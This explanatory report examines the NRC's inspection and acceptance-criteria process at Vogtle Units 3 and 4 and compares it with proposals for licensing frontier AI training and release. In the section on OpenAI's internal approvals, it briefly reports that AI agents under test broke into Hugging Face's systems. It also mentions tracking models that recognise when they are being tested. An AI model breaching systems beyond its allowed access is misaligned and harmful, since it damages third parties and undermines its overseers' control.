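The second unit benefited from practice on the first. In hot functional testing, operators heat the plant's systems to operating conditions without fuel in the reactor. The tests took 94 days at Unit 3 and 42 at Unit 4, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*.

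### The electrical cables at Unit 3

The most serious construction defect the NRC recorded at Unit 3 concerned electrical cables. A reactor has duplicate safety systems, and their cables must run apart from one another and from ordinary cables so that one fire or other accident cannot disable both systems. Inside certain cabinets, the design specification required a gap of one inch (2.5 centimetres) between safety cables and ordinary ones, but workers had not kept to the required separation. Many of the supports meant to hold the cable trays in place during an earthquake were also deficient.

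Accounts differ on whether the NRC or the plant's owners first noticed the cable installation errors. The NRC (2021) announced a special inspection on 21 June 2021 to find out why the cable system needed so much repair work. S&P Global (2021) reported that the inspection came after the plant's owners reported significant installation errors, which had already taken thousands of hours to correct. ENR's *Vogtle Project Owners Quality Assurance Gets NRC Scrutiny* instead reported that the NRC acted after it discovered the repairs. According to ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays*, the utility later replied that Southern Nuclear had investigated and reported the problem itself before the inspection began.

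These accounts are compatible if the company found the bad cables and the NRC then found that the company had been too slow. The NRC's finding is well documented. In November 2021 it issued two findings against Southern Nuclear, one for failing to identify and correct the defects promptly and the other for failing to keep the one-inch gap. It rated both White, the second least serious of four grades (Green, White, Yellow and Red). Southern Nuclear traced the root cause to project leaders who had not fully applied the quality assurance rules to the installation of safety-related electrical equipment. The NRC kept the unit under closer oversight until it had checked the corrective work in March 2022.

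Quality assurance failed first, the company's own investigation then found at least part of the problem, and NRC inspectors established how far the failure went. The ITAAC did not detect it. The NRC classed both White findings as construction findings, meaning it did not consider them material to a particular acceptance criterion. But in a statement quoted by Utility Dive (2021), the NRC warned that the defects "would prevent the plant from operating within the NRC's regulations" if left uncorrected. It added that the public faced no increased risk in the meantime because the reactor held no fuel.

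The list did contain an entry on cable separation, number 801. A year later, on 21 June 2022, NRC inspectors found that cables serving four valves still lacked the required gap, and this time they tied the defect to that entry, according to a summary in the NRC's files. They rated the finding Green, the lowest grade, and closed it in a report of 13 July, 16 days before Southern Nuclear declared all the entries complete. An inspector, rather than the entry, brought the defect to light, but the entry meant that it had to be resolved before the 103(g) finding, because the staff would not accept an entry while a related finding was open.

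It is unclear whether the ITAAC would have caught the original problem without the special inspection. Southern Nuclear would eventually have had to inspect cable separation for entry 801, and a careful final inspection might have found many of the bad cables. But the company's leaders had already failed to apply the quality rules to this work. An acceptance criterion checked by the builder is a weak safeguard if the builder checks poorly, and the NRC's independent inspections are meant to make up for that.

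Inspections of a company's working culture may not give much warning either. In December 2020 the NRC checked whether staff in the electrical quality control department of Bechtel, the main construction contractor, felt free to raise safety concerns. From a limited set of interviews and surveys, it found no evidence that anyone was discouraging them. The cable defects became public about six months later. The two findings do not contradict each other, since workers may have felt free to speak and still missed the defects, but the favourable finding about culture did not guarantee that the wiring was sound.

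The NRC made 121 inspection findings during Unit 3's construction. It tied 64 to an acceptance criterion and rated all 64 Green. It also rated the other 57 Green, except for the two cable findings. The most serious defects inspectors found were therefore outside the ITAAC, though two cases are too few to show that this is typical.

### What two completed cases can show

Vogtle Units 3 and 4 appear to be the only reactors that have gone through the whole process, and the NRC does not appear to have refused a 103(g) finding to any plant. The V.C. Summer project in South Carolina came closest to being a third case. It received combined licences on 30 March 2012, seven weeks after Vogtle, according to the NRC's *Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations Part 52 Implementation* (2013). Its owners abandoned both unfinished reactors in 2017.

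The lack of refusals is only weak evidence that the NRC is lenient or that the plants were good, because a company asks for the finding only when it believes it has closed every entry. If the NRC rejects a notification, the company fixes the problem and tries again, so failures normally show up as delays. The Vogtle units were originally planned to operate by 2016 and 2017 but were long delayed.

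In a presentation on the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*, the agency's staff concluded that they had achieved reasonable assurance of safety, had not unnecessarily delayed construction, and had used resources efficiently "with some exceptions". The staff were in a good position to know, but they were assessing their own work. A wrong finding might also go unnoticed for years, for instance until a safety system fails the first time it is needed.

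Two successes are also weak evidence of how often the process would fail. Even if the units were independent trials, a process that failed 78% of the time would still produce two successes in a row about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The units were not independent, because they shared a design, site, operator and regulator, and the second team learned from the first.

Vogtle shows that the process is workable. The NRC and a company can agree on several hundred criteria before construction, keep track of them for a decade while the list changes, and reach a final decision within days of the last one being completed. In 1989 it was unclear whether this could be done. Vogtle did not test what happens when a finished plant fails a criterion that its owner can neither meet nor persuade the NRC to change. The NRC would then have to keep a completed reactor idle, which it has not yet had to do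 under a combined licence.

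## How criteria can be changed or contested after the licence is issued

A company that cannot meet a criterion, or finds it badly written, can ask the NRC to change it. Southern Nuclear did this many times at Vogtle. The NRC has less freedom to change the criteria on its own initiative. A combined licence gives the company what the agency calls finality, which means the NRC treats certain questions as settled and may reopen them only on grounds listed in its regulations.

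### Which questions the licence closes

At the licence hearing, opponents cannot contest the certified part of a design, but they can contest any departure from it that needs the NRC's approval. In its 2026 proposal to revise the rules, the NRC explains that opponents also cannot contest the certified part if the company later applies to amend or renew the licence, or at the hearing before operation.

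The NRC can still change a certified design by issuing a new regulation on any of seven grounds, which include protecting public health and safety and correcting a material error in the design. The regulation normally applies to every plant that uses the design. The NRC can also order a change at a single plant, but only in special circumstances, and it has to consider whether those circumstances outweigh any loss of safety from making the plant less standard. Standardisation counts as a safety benefit because plants of the same design can share construction methods, training and maintenance practices.

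These limits protect the criteria themselves, so the NRC can still reopen a closed ITAAC entry when new information undermines the evidence for it.

### Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 2*

A company that wants to change its design has to follow different procedures depending on where the information appears in the design control document, which describes the certified design. The document sorts the information into tiers:

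- **Tier 1** is the part that the NRC has both approved and certified. It contains the ITAAC and the design descriptions, along with definitions, assumptions about the site, and requirements for connecting the standard design to the rest of the plant.
- **Tier 2** is more detailed. The NRC has approved it but not certified it. A company can usually change it without asking the NRC, unless the change meets one of a set of safety criteria, for example by causing more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident.
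- **Tier 2\*** is information that the NRC would otherwise have put in Tier 1. The company needs a licence amendment to change it.

Changing anything in Tier 1 has required an exemption. A design certification is a regulation, and an exemption is the NRC's permission not to follow one. Section 185 b of the Atomic Energy Act also requires the NRC to include the ITAAC in the licence. To change even one word of an ITAAC entry from a certified design, a company has therefore needed both an exemption and a licence amendment.

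For the amendment, the NRC considers whether the revised list is still "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance. For the exemption, it considers, among other things, whether special circumstances outweigh any loss of safety from reduced standardisation.

An amendment also lets opponents request a hearing, where they can argue that the new criterion is too weak. A request need not delay construction, because the Act lets the NRC put the amendment into effect before the hearing if it finds that the change involves "no significant hazards consideration".

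### Changes to the Vogtle licences

By 9 August 2023, the NRC had completed 195 amendment requests for Vogtle Units 3 and 4, according to its lessons-learned report on Part 52 construction. Of these, 104 (53%) included an exemption from Tier 1. The requests covered many kinds of licence changes, so the total does not show how many altered an ITAAC entry. The average review time rose from 164 days in 2013 to 250 days in 2016, and in 2017 NRC managers set a goal of finishing 90% of reviews within 180 days. The report concludes that the agency almost always acted by the date the company requested.

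One request concerned a flow test on the accumulators, which are pressurised tanks that inject water into the reactor in an accident. The ITAAC entry required them to be pressurised with nitrogen. The plant's nitrogen system was not ready, so Southern Nuclear wanted to use compressed air to finish the test sooner. Air was technically acceptable, but the company still had to apply for an amendment and an exemption. The NRC later concluded that the entry had not needed to name the gas.

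Another entry could not be met as written. It required an "as-built" inspection of the protective sheaths on certain temperature-sensor cables, which meant inspecting them in their final position. Workers could install the sensors only after loading the fuel, but Southern Nuclear could not load the fuel until the NRC had found that the plant met every criterion. In October 2021, more than nine years after the licence was issued, the company asked the NRC to remove the "as-built" requirement, and the NRC agreed.

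Amendments like these correct a faulty test without lowering the standard of safety. A request to relax a limit needs closer scrutiny, because a builder that had missed the limit would make the same request. The NRC (2017) granted an amendment and an exemption that allowed more variation in the thickness of some concrete walls inside the containment building. Part of the change exceeded the tolerance in an American Concrete Institute standard. A wall that is slightly too thick or too thin may still be safe, depending on the engineering case for that wall. The number of amendments is therefore a poor measure of how strict the NRC was.

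Even trivial changes needed both an amendment and an exemption. The NRC granted an exemption along with Amendment 56, which corrected editorial errors in Tier 1 and the matching part of the licence. Amendments could also introduce errors. The NRC's *Error in Amendment No. 167/165 COL Pages* includes an email describing how Southern Nuclear's staff, while closing entry 782, noticed that the licence differed from the text the company had requested. The company asked for corrected pages. Small discrepancies mattered because NRC reviewers compared each closure notification with the licence word for word.

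### Disputes over wording and numbers

Some disputes between the company and the NRC were about what an entry meant, and did not lead to an amendment. According to the NRC's report, Southern Nuclear read an entry on controlling access by people and vehicles as requiring a simple inspection of how the barriers were arranged, but the NRC had also meant the company to check that the equipment worked. Southern Nuclear eventually did the tests, but the disagreement came to light late because the company's advance notice had not described its method in enough detail.

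Several other entries required tests at "pre-operational" pressure, temperature and flow. Neither the licence nor the plant's safety analysis report gave values for these conditions. The missing values mattered for the valves that lower the reactor's pressure in an accident. Testing them at full operating conditions would have discharged the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the reactor's pressure, into the containment building and put the plant through a severe transient.

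Precise numbers avoid this kind of dispute but can turn a negligible miss into a formal failure. One criterion required the dry film of a protective coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. The NRC found a batch at 99.88, or 0.12% too low. The company had to write a report justifying its use of the batch, which the NRC then had to review. The NRC's report recommends adding tolerances where appropriate or using fewer numbers. But using fewer numbers would leave more to judgement, which would make disputes like the one over access control more likely.

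The NRC also softened the effect of some entries without rewriting them. Certain entries required components and piping to comply with a whole section of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code. The NRC had meant them to cover whether the equipment could contain pressure, but as written they also covered weld splatter, the small drops of metal that welding can leave behind. The NRC created a category of "minor" ITAAC findings for such defects. This was a sensible way to avoid disproportionate paperwork, since the company still had to resolve any breach of the code. But it shows that the NRC needed some discretion even with criteria it had fixed in advance.

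### Merging entries

Southern Nuclear asked for the mergers and deletions on the Unit 3 list mainly to reduce its administrative work, according to the NRC's report. Each closure notification went through several internal reviews and approvals before the company sent it to the agency.

The NRC found drawbacks in merging entries. Some merged entries were large and complex, and the company could not close them until near the end of construction even if it had finished parts of the work years earlier. The NRC's rules also didn't prevent a company from sending closure notifications for several entries together, which would reduce the number of submissions without merging. The report recommends choosing sensibly sized entries before the NRC issues the licence.

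### What the July 2026 proposal would change

In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is under way. The NRC (2026) announced its proposed rule on 1 July 2026. The rule would reduce the agency's own powers only modestly. The NRC could no longer change a certified design just to increase standardisation, but it would keep the other six grounds for making changes, including public safety.

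The proposal would make a bigger difference to changes that companies want. For an AP1000 under construction, the general rules would change as follows:

| Information | Current requirement | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ITAAC | Licence amendment and exemption | Licence amendment |
| Tier 1 design descriptions | Exemption | No approval unless the change meets a safety criterion, in which case an exemption |
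| Other Tier 1 information | Exemption | Exemption |
| Tier 2* | Licence amendment | Same as Tier 2 |
| Tier 2 | No approval unless the change meets a safety criterion, in which case a licence amendment | Broadly the same, with wider criteria for severe accidents |

The NRC had required licence amendments even for edits to a bibliography, because the whole document containing it was Tier 2*. In September 2018 it let Southern Nuclear use the Tier 2 procedure for Tier 2* changes at Vogtle, with nine additional criteria for deciding when a change still needed an amendment.

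The NRC's argument for no longer requiring an exemption to change ITAAC is convincing. When it reviews the licence amendment, it already has to decide whether the revised ITAAC are necessary and sufficient, and it found at Vogtle that also applying the exemption criteria gave no further assurance of safety. It could not drop the amendment requirement too, because the Act requires the ITAAC to be in the licence.

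The NRC also wants to stop weighing each company's exemption request against the loss of standardisation. It notes that it never rejected a Vogtle request solely on that ground. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because after work stopped at V.C. Summer in 2017, no other American project was building AP1000s and there was little standardisation left to protect. Standardisation could matter more if several companies were building the same design and each wanted different changes.

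The proposal for Tier 1 design descriptions carries more risk. The company would need the NRC's approval for a change only if it decided that the change met one of the safety criteria. The NRC argues that Tier 1 contains too much detail, so companies have had to seek approval for changes with little bearing on safety. Companies already apply similar criteria to Tier 2. But the ITAAC verify features in the design descriptions, so the company's own check on whether the affected entries were still valid after a change would matter more.

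Opponents would also have less to contest at the hearing before operation. The NRC treats a change to Tier 2 information as already settled at that hearing if the company made it under the existing procedure and did not need approval. The proposal would extend this to Tier 1 design descriptions. Opponents could presumably still argue that the company had misapplied the procedure, but not that the NRC should have considered the change afresh.

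The proposal is stricter in one respect, because it would extend the safety criteria for severe accidents, in which the reactor core is badly damaged, to all severe-accident features. The criteria now cover only features that deal with molten fuel after it has escaped from the reactor vessel. NRC staff warned in 2012 that, in the worst case, a company could permanently take other severe-accident features out of service without prior approval. Tier 1 usually contained enough detail to require a review of any major change, but the proposal would loosen control over Tier 1, which is why it would also extend the criteria.

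The July proposal does not appear to be final yet. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* gives the executive order's deadlines as nine months for proposing new rules and 18 months for completing them. The NRC missed the first by more than four months, and the second falls on 23 November 2026. In October, the NRC completed a separate rule on reusing government test data and called it "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, so the July proposal must still have been pending then.

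### The hearing before operation

Members of the public can ask for a hearing on whether the plant meets its acceptance criteria, though the NRC calls this a "very narrow opportunity". Between 210 and 285 days before the company plans to load fuel, the NRC publishes a notice inviting requests, according to its *Pre-Operational ITAAC Hearing Process for New Reactors*. People then have 60 days to submit them.

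An applicant must have standing, which means a sufficient personal stake in the outcome, and must raise an admissible argument. The Atomic Energy Act also requires a prima facie showing on two points, which means offering enough evidence to support each point unless someone rebuts it:

1. The plant has not met, or will not meet, at least one acceptance criterion.
2. The failure would prevent the NRC from having reasonable assurance that it can adequately protect public health and safety.

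The second point adds to the first because a plant can miss a criterion without endangering anyone. The NRC can include a criterion only if it is "necessary" for reasonable assurance, but that assurance concerns whether the plant conforms to its licence and the law. An opponent could easily have shown that the coating, at 99.88 pounds per cubic foot, missed its criterion, but would have struggled to show that the shortfall threatened the public. The NRC still has to find that the plant meets every criterion, including those that nobody could challenge on safety grounds.

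The commissioners decide whether to grant a hearing and whether its procedures will be formal or informal. Under procedures published in July 2016, the NRC aims to finish the whole process within 210 days. After the 60-day period for hearing requests, the company and the NRC staff have 25 days to answer. The commissioners intend to rule on the request within another 30 days. If they grant it, the hearing phase takes about 70 to 94 days, including the exchange of documents, written testimony, the oral hearing and the decision. The longest schedule takes 209 days (60 + 25 + 30 + 94), so a notice published on the last permitted day leaves one day to spare.

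The Act requires the NRC to decide the dispute before the planned fuel loading "to the maximum possible extent". If the hearing runs late, the NRC can allow interim operation, in which the plant runs while the case continues. Interim operation requires the staff to find that the plant meets all the criteria, and the commissioners to find reasonable assurance of adequate protection during the interim period. So the staff can conclude that the plant meets a criterion while opponents are still arguing that it does not.

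Neither Vogtle unit appears to have had such a hearing, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one. The timetable and the provision for interim operation are therefore probably untested.

On 3 November 2026, the NRC published a new rule on contested licensing cases, which applies to proceedings announced from 3 December. According to the National Law Review, the rule sorts many contested cases into three scheduling tracks by complexity, but the tracks do not cover hearings on initial operation under a combined licence. They do cover hearings on licence amendments, and a challenge to a change in an ITAAC entry would generally go on the "focused" track, which the NRC expects to take about 11 to 13.5 months. The rule also requires opponents to identify the legal requirement behind each argument and to state whether they think the application is inadequate or leaves something out.

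### Whether the hearing is too narrow

At the hearing before operation, opponents cannot argue that the safety analysis was wrong or that a criterion was too weak. They can use new information about the site only if it bears on whether the plant meets a criterion. Judge Wald objected to similar limits in the 1989 rule, and the 1992 Act did not resolve her objection.

It is also hard to get a hearing on the one question that remains open. The deadline can pass before anyone discovers the relevant defect. Southern Nuclear loaded fuel into Unit 3 in October 2022. Even if the NRC had known that date in advance and published its notice as late as possible, the 60-day period for requesting a hearing would have ended by 3 June 2022. On 21 June, NRC inspectors found the cable defect that they tied to entry 801. A late request would have needed good cause as well as the usual showing.

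Opponents also have limited access to the evidence. They can read the closure notifications and the company's plans for completing the remaining entries, but the detailed records stay at the plant. Unless a worker or an inspection report reveals a problem, an outsider may have little basis for claiming that a particular test was defective. The formal exchange of documents begins only after the commissioners grant the hearing.

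The main defence of the narrow hearing is that a wider one would weaken the incentive the combined licence gives companies to finish their designs early. If opponents could reargue the design once the plant was complete, the company would face the same risk as the owners of Seabrook. In its lessons-learned report, the NRC says that one goal of Part 52 is to eliminate unnecessary delay for completed plants. At both Unit 3 and Unit 4, the NRC made its finding about a week after Southern Nuclear declared the ITAAC complete. The hearing is also an additional safeguard, since the NRC must make its own finding whether or not anyone requests a hearing.

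This is a good argument for limiting what the hearing covers, but a weaker one for making the hearing so hard to obtain. Nobody could have argued at the licence hearing about whether workers had installed the cables correctly, because the cables weren't there yet. Letting more people raise that question later would not reopen anything the company had settled. It might cause delay, but interim operation already offers a way to limit that. However, once a reactor has run, parts of it are radioactive, so inspections and repairs are harder if the opponents turn out to be right.

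### When the criteria lapse

The ITAAC stop being requirements when the NRC makes the 103(g) finding, except for any entries on which the commissioners have granted a hearing. Those entries remain requirements until the commissioners take final action in the case, and then all the ITAAC expire. According to a template for the NRC's basis documents, the company must still follow the rules in 10 CFR 52.98 when it later changes the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis report.

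The lapse makes sense because many entries describe a test that the company performs once, on a plant without fuel, and enforcing them for decades would serve little purpose. But if someone discovered years later that the plant had never met a criterion, the NRC could not enforce the expired entry and would have to rely on another requirement, such as the technical specifications, the design description or the duty to give the agency accurate information.

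The rest of Tier 1 remains in force for the life of the plant. In July 2024 Southern Nuclear asked the NRC to convert the remaining Tier 1 and Tier 2* information for Vogtle into Tier 2, so that it could make all changes under one procedure. The NRC replied that the request raised policy questions better suited to a new regulation, and the company withdrew it in September. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let companies use the Tier 2 procedure for all of this information once a plant had first reached full power.

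## Proposals to approve an AI model before and after training

At the end of 2026, no government appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. Existing laws mostly make developers assess risks and disclose how they manage them. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and work to reduce the risks, but can start training without permission. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

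OpenAI applies these duties mainly to models already in use. In May, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit the two laws. The framework's risk assessments cover models that the company has released to outsiders and, for some risks, models that only its own staff use.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court.

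None of these measures lets a regulator stop a training run because a test result is missing or bad. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) reserve the term "approval regulation" for regimes in which the regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The combined licence and several proposals for AI fit this definition.

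### Certification on the aircraft pattern

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for approving a model before and after training, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A new agency, called the Federal AI Administration, would oversee a model from early planning until after its release. The developer would need the agency's approval to move from each phase to the next.

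The scheme would cover any model whose developer plans to train it with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), including fine-tuning. Salvador took the figure from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. No model had passed this threshold when Salvador wrote in August 2024. He chose a computation threshold because a developer can estimate computation before training and a regulator can check it. The agency could also extend the scheme to a smaller model with an unusual design.

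To get a training authorisation, the developer would submit:

- the model's architecture, its training data and the intended use;
- a timetable, with the amount of computation for each stage of training;
- predictions of how well the model will perform at several points during training, each with a tolerance range;
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the developer predicts;
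- evidence that the data centres can keep thieves from copying the model.

The agency would examine the predictions most closely. Developers can base them partly on scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computation used in training and how well the resulting model predicts text. During training, the developer would save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and test them. If the results fell outside the tolerance range, the developer would have to revise its later predictions. The agency could pause the run if, for example, the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further.

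Salvador argues that this would encourage honest forecasts. A developer that predicted too much would have to pay for unnecessary safety and security measures, and one that predicted too little would risk a pause. But the incentive could be weaker for particularly novel models, where good forecasts would be most useful, because the agency could accept wide tolerance ranges for them.

The training authorisation has a narrower purpose than a combined licence. It establishes that the developer can train the model without losing control of it or letting someone steal it, but does not set out what the finished model must do to be approved for release. Salvador suggests that a first version of the scheme could leave out approval before training and add it once models become more attractive to thieves.

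### Writing the criteria during training

The agency and the developer would write the criteria for release together during training, in a "certification basis" for which the agency would have the main responsibility. The developer would take the lead on a second document, the certification plan, which describes the experiments that will show whether the model meets each requirement. The certification basis roughly corresponds to the right-hand column of an ITAAC table, and the certification plan to the middle column.

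Salvador's examples from aviation are as precise as anything in the Vogtle licence. For instance, after take-off, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from a height of 400 feet. He wants requirements for AI models to be specific too, with numbers where possible, and to have tests that reliably distinguish models that comply from those that don't. Together, the requirements should cover everything that matters for the planned use. He warns that being specific conflicts with covering everything, because a list of very specific requirements can leave out something important while giving "an illusion of safety assurance".

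Part of the certification basis would come from standard federal regulations, which a developer could read before training. The agency would add special conditions for unusual features, as the FAA did for the Airbus A380, which had 32. In Salvador's AI example, checkpoint tests suggest that the finished model will be able to use the internet by itself. The agency then adds a special condition requiring the model to obey the files that list which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid.

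How much this differs from a combined licence depends on the size of the standard part. At Vogtle Unit 3, nearly all the original ITAAC entries came from the certified design. If an AI regulator had a standard code that complete, developers would know nearly all the criteria before training. But Salvador recommends that early certification bases rely more on broad principles, because regulators will have little experience and nobody will understand the models well. The first developers to go through the process would therefore begin training without knowing most of the criteria they had to meet.

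Criteria written late can cover abilities that nobody foresaw, and work on them need not delay the developer, since training takes several months anyway. But by then the developer has spent most of the money, which puts it in much the same position as a reactor company with only a construction permit. The regulator's job is also harder, because it has to decide what counts as a pass when it already has a fair idea of whether an expensive model will pass. In this respect Salvador's scheme is closer to the two-step route of Part 50 than to Part 52.

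### Testing the finished model

After training, the developer would run the experiments in the certification plan, eliciting the model's worst behaviour as well as its typical behaviour. A single test score would be enough for some requirements. For more abstract ones, the developer would write an argument that divides the requirement into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

The agency would have full access to the model, including its internal numbers. It would repeat a representative sample of the experiments and could run its own private tests. Salvador suggests not telling the developer which experiments the agency will repeat, so that the developer cannot be careful with only those. This check would be stronger than the NRC's review of the closure notifications at Vogtle, in which reviewers did not repeat the tests.

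If the model failed a requirement, the developer could offer more evidence, change the model, or propose a more limited use for it. Changing the model would be expensive, because any further fine-tuning might affect its behaviour elsewhere and the developer would have to repeat a large sample of the tests that the model had already passed. At Vogtle, by contrast, workers could replace a valve's motor and repeat only the test for that valve. Proposing a more limited use could allow the same model to be approved without meeting the requirement it had failed. This is reasonable if the limit removes the danger, and it resembles Southern Nuclear's amendments to ITAAC entries that did not suit the plant.

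An approved model would come with a document stating the only conditions under which the developer could deploy it. Testing would continue after release, because new software built around a model can make it more capable. The ITAAC have no equivalent to this later testing, and lapse once the NRC has made the 103(g) finding.

### Permission for the training run

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how a government could reach approval regulation in small steps. A developer would first only have to notify the government of a planned frontier training run. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, possibly as a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and Belfield would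 apply the method to the training run itself. Finally, a regulator might have to approve the run before it could start, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

Release would be a separate decision. Developers would begin by sharing the results of their own safety tests, and independent bodies such as government AI safety institutes would later run tests too. A regulator could then refuse to authorise a potentially dangerous model, or ask for more tests, more safeguards or further fine-tuning. Belfield leaves the content of the tests to the safety institutes and to standards bodies. The developer's submission before training would probably include its plans for evaluations, but he does not say that the regulator would fix the passing results at that point, as happens with the acceptance criteria in an ITAAC entry.

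Belfield bases much of his case on the scale of frontier training. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and he expects that runs of 2 × 10²⁹, 2,000 times the threshold in Salvador's scheme, could be possible by 2030. Such a run would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, and hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. A regulator would have to watch only five to ten companies, and could deny advanced chips to any that refused to cooperate. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let smaller projects reach the frontier.

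In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a scheme in which a developer would need approval to train a model, to publish its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and to let other companies' software use it over the internet. They cite the NRC as an example of accident prevention, and note that a reactor developer has to satisfy the requirements for both a construction permit and an operating licence. That is the two-step route, not the combined licence. But they come closer to the combined licence than Salvador does in suggesting that approval regulation would require developers to make a safety case for releasing a model before they begin to develop it.

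They mainly ask whether such a scheme would survive in American courts, and they are fairly optimistic. They think the constitutional protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow an approval scheme even if some protection applied. They see administrative law as a bigger obstacle, because Congress would have to pass a new statute to give an agency the power, and the agency's normal rulemaking might be too slow for AI. The NRC's experience supports the concern about speed, since its review of a single licence amendment at Vogtle typically took months, and frontier training runs usually last only a few months.

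Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The 1989 reform of reactor licensing was largely about the same question.

### OpenAI's internal approvals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since then, OpenAI has adopted some approval steps. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to how well it scores. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new levels of capability make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

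According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a serious safety alert. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models can recognise when they are being tested, and set a level of this ability that would block further progress. That level would be a real acceptance criterion, fixed before the result is known. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so the safety case concerns only whether the company can conduct the training safely.

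OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the approach to later stages. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before release. Each review is therefore a hold point, meaning that the model may not advance until it passes the check. OpenAI says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This is some evidence that the reviews can hold a model back, but the overseers are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. At Vogtle, by contrast, the overseer was a federal regulator, the NRC, and Southern Nuclear could not overrule it when it rejected a closure notification.

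OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common limits for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a fixed capability threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of *n* pieces, it is

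perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*),

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first piece before seeing it, and so on. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower figure.

A number like this is attractive because a regulator can set it in advance and a developer can measure it throughout training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because these come from the company's internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play.

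### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell wrote before most of these proposals were made, but their objections apply to all of them. They examined what makes approval regulation work for medicines at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found that frontier AI lacks several of the necessary conditions.

One condition is a clearly defined product. A drug company tests and sells the same molecule, but users of an AI model can fine-tune it or build it into software that gives it new abilities. It is unclear how much has to change before the result counts as a new product, or how far evidence about one version applies to another. The company that deploys a model may not have trained it, and may lack the information to test it properly.

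Regulators also need to know what to look for. Drug trials can measure the risk of liver damage, for example, because doctors know what liver damage is and enough patients take part to give meaningful statistics. With AI, there may be no sound way to assign a probability to a harm, and there may be harms that nobody has imagined. Much safety testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and they can only try what occurs to them. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

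This objection looks slightly stronger when AI is compared with drugs than when it is compared with reactors. The NRC had no large sample of AP1000 accidents to study either, but it could rely on calculations based on well-understood physics. An AI regulator would have neither large samples nor calculations of that kind.

Finally, regulators must be able to see what companies are doing and stop them if necessary. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and banks send them hundreds of indicators every quarter. Nothing similar exists for AI developers, who have reasons to keep information about their models private. Even the FDA has trouble with oversight. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A developer might also train a model in secret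 or move to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that it is hard to build a reactor outside the regulatory system. A very large training run is also hard to hide because it needs so much computing power, but that would change if training became cheaper.

Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. The FDA developed over decades. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but companies did not need approval before selling most drugs until the 1930s, and did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. AI regulation could begin similarly, with registration, reporting and better tests. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that Europe, which once had weaker drug rules than the United States, tightened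 them over time instead of competing to attract companies.

Their support is limited. They do not claim that approval regulation is the right end point for AI policy, and they recognise that learning gradually is risky because a catastrophe might be hard to recover from. The FDA gained its main powers after disasters that killed or injured many people but left the country able to respond. If an AI disaster could be much worse, there is a case for introducing approval before regulators have learned how to do it well.

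### The proposals beside the combined licence

| | When are the criteria fixed? | Who writes them? | Who tests? | What has to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
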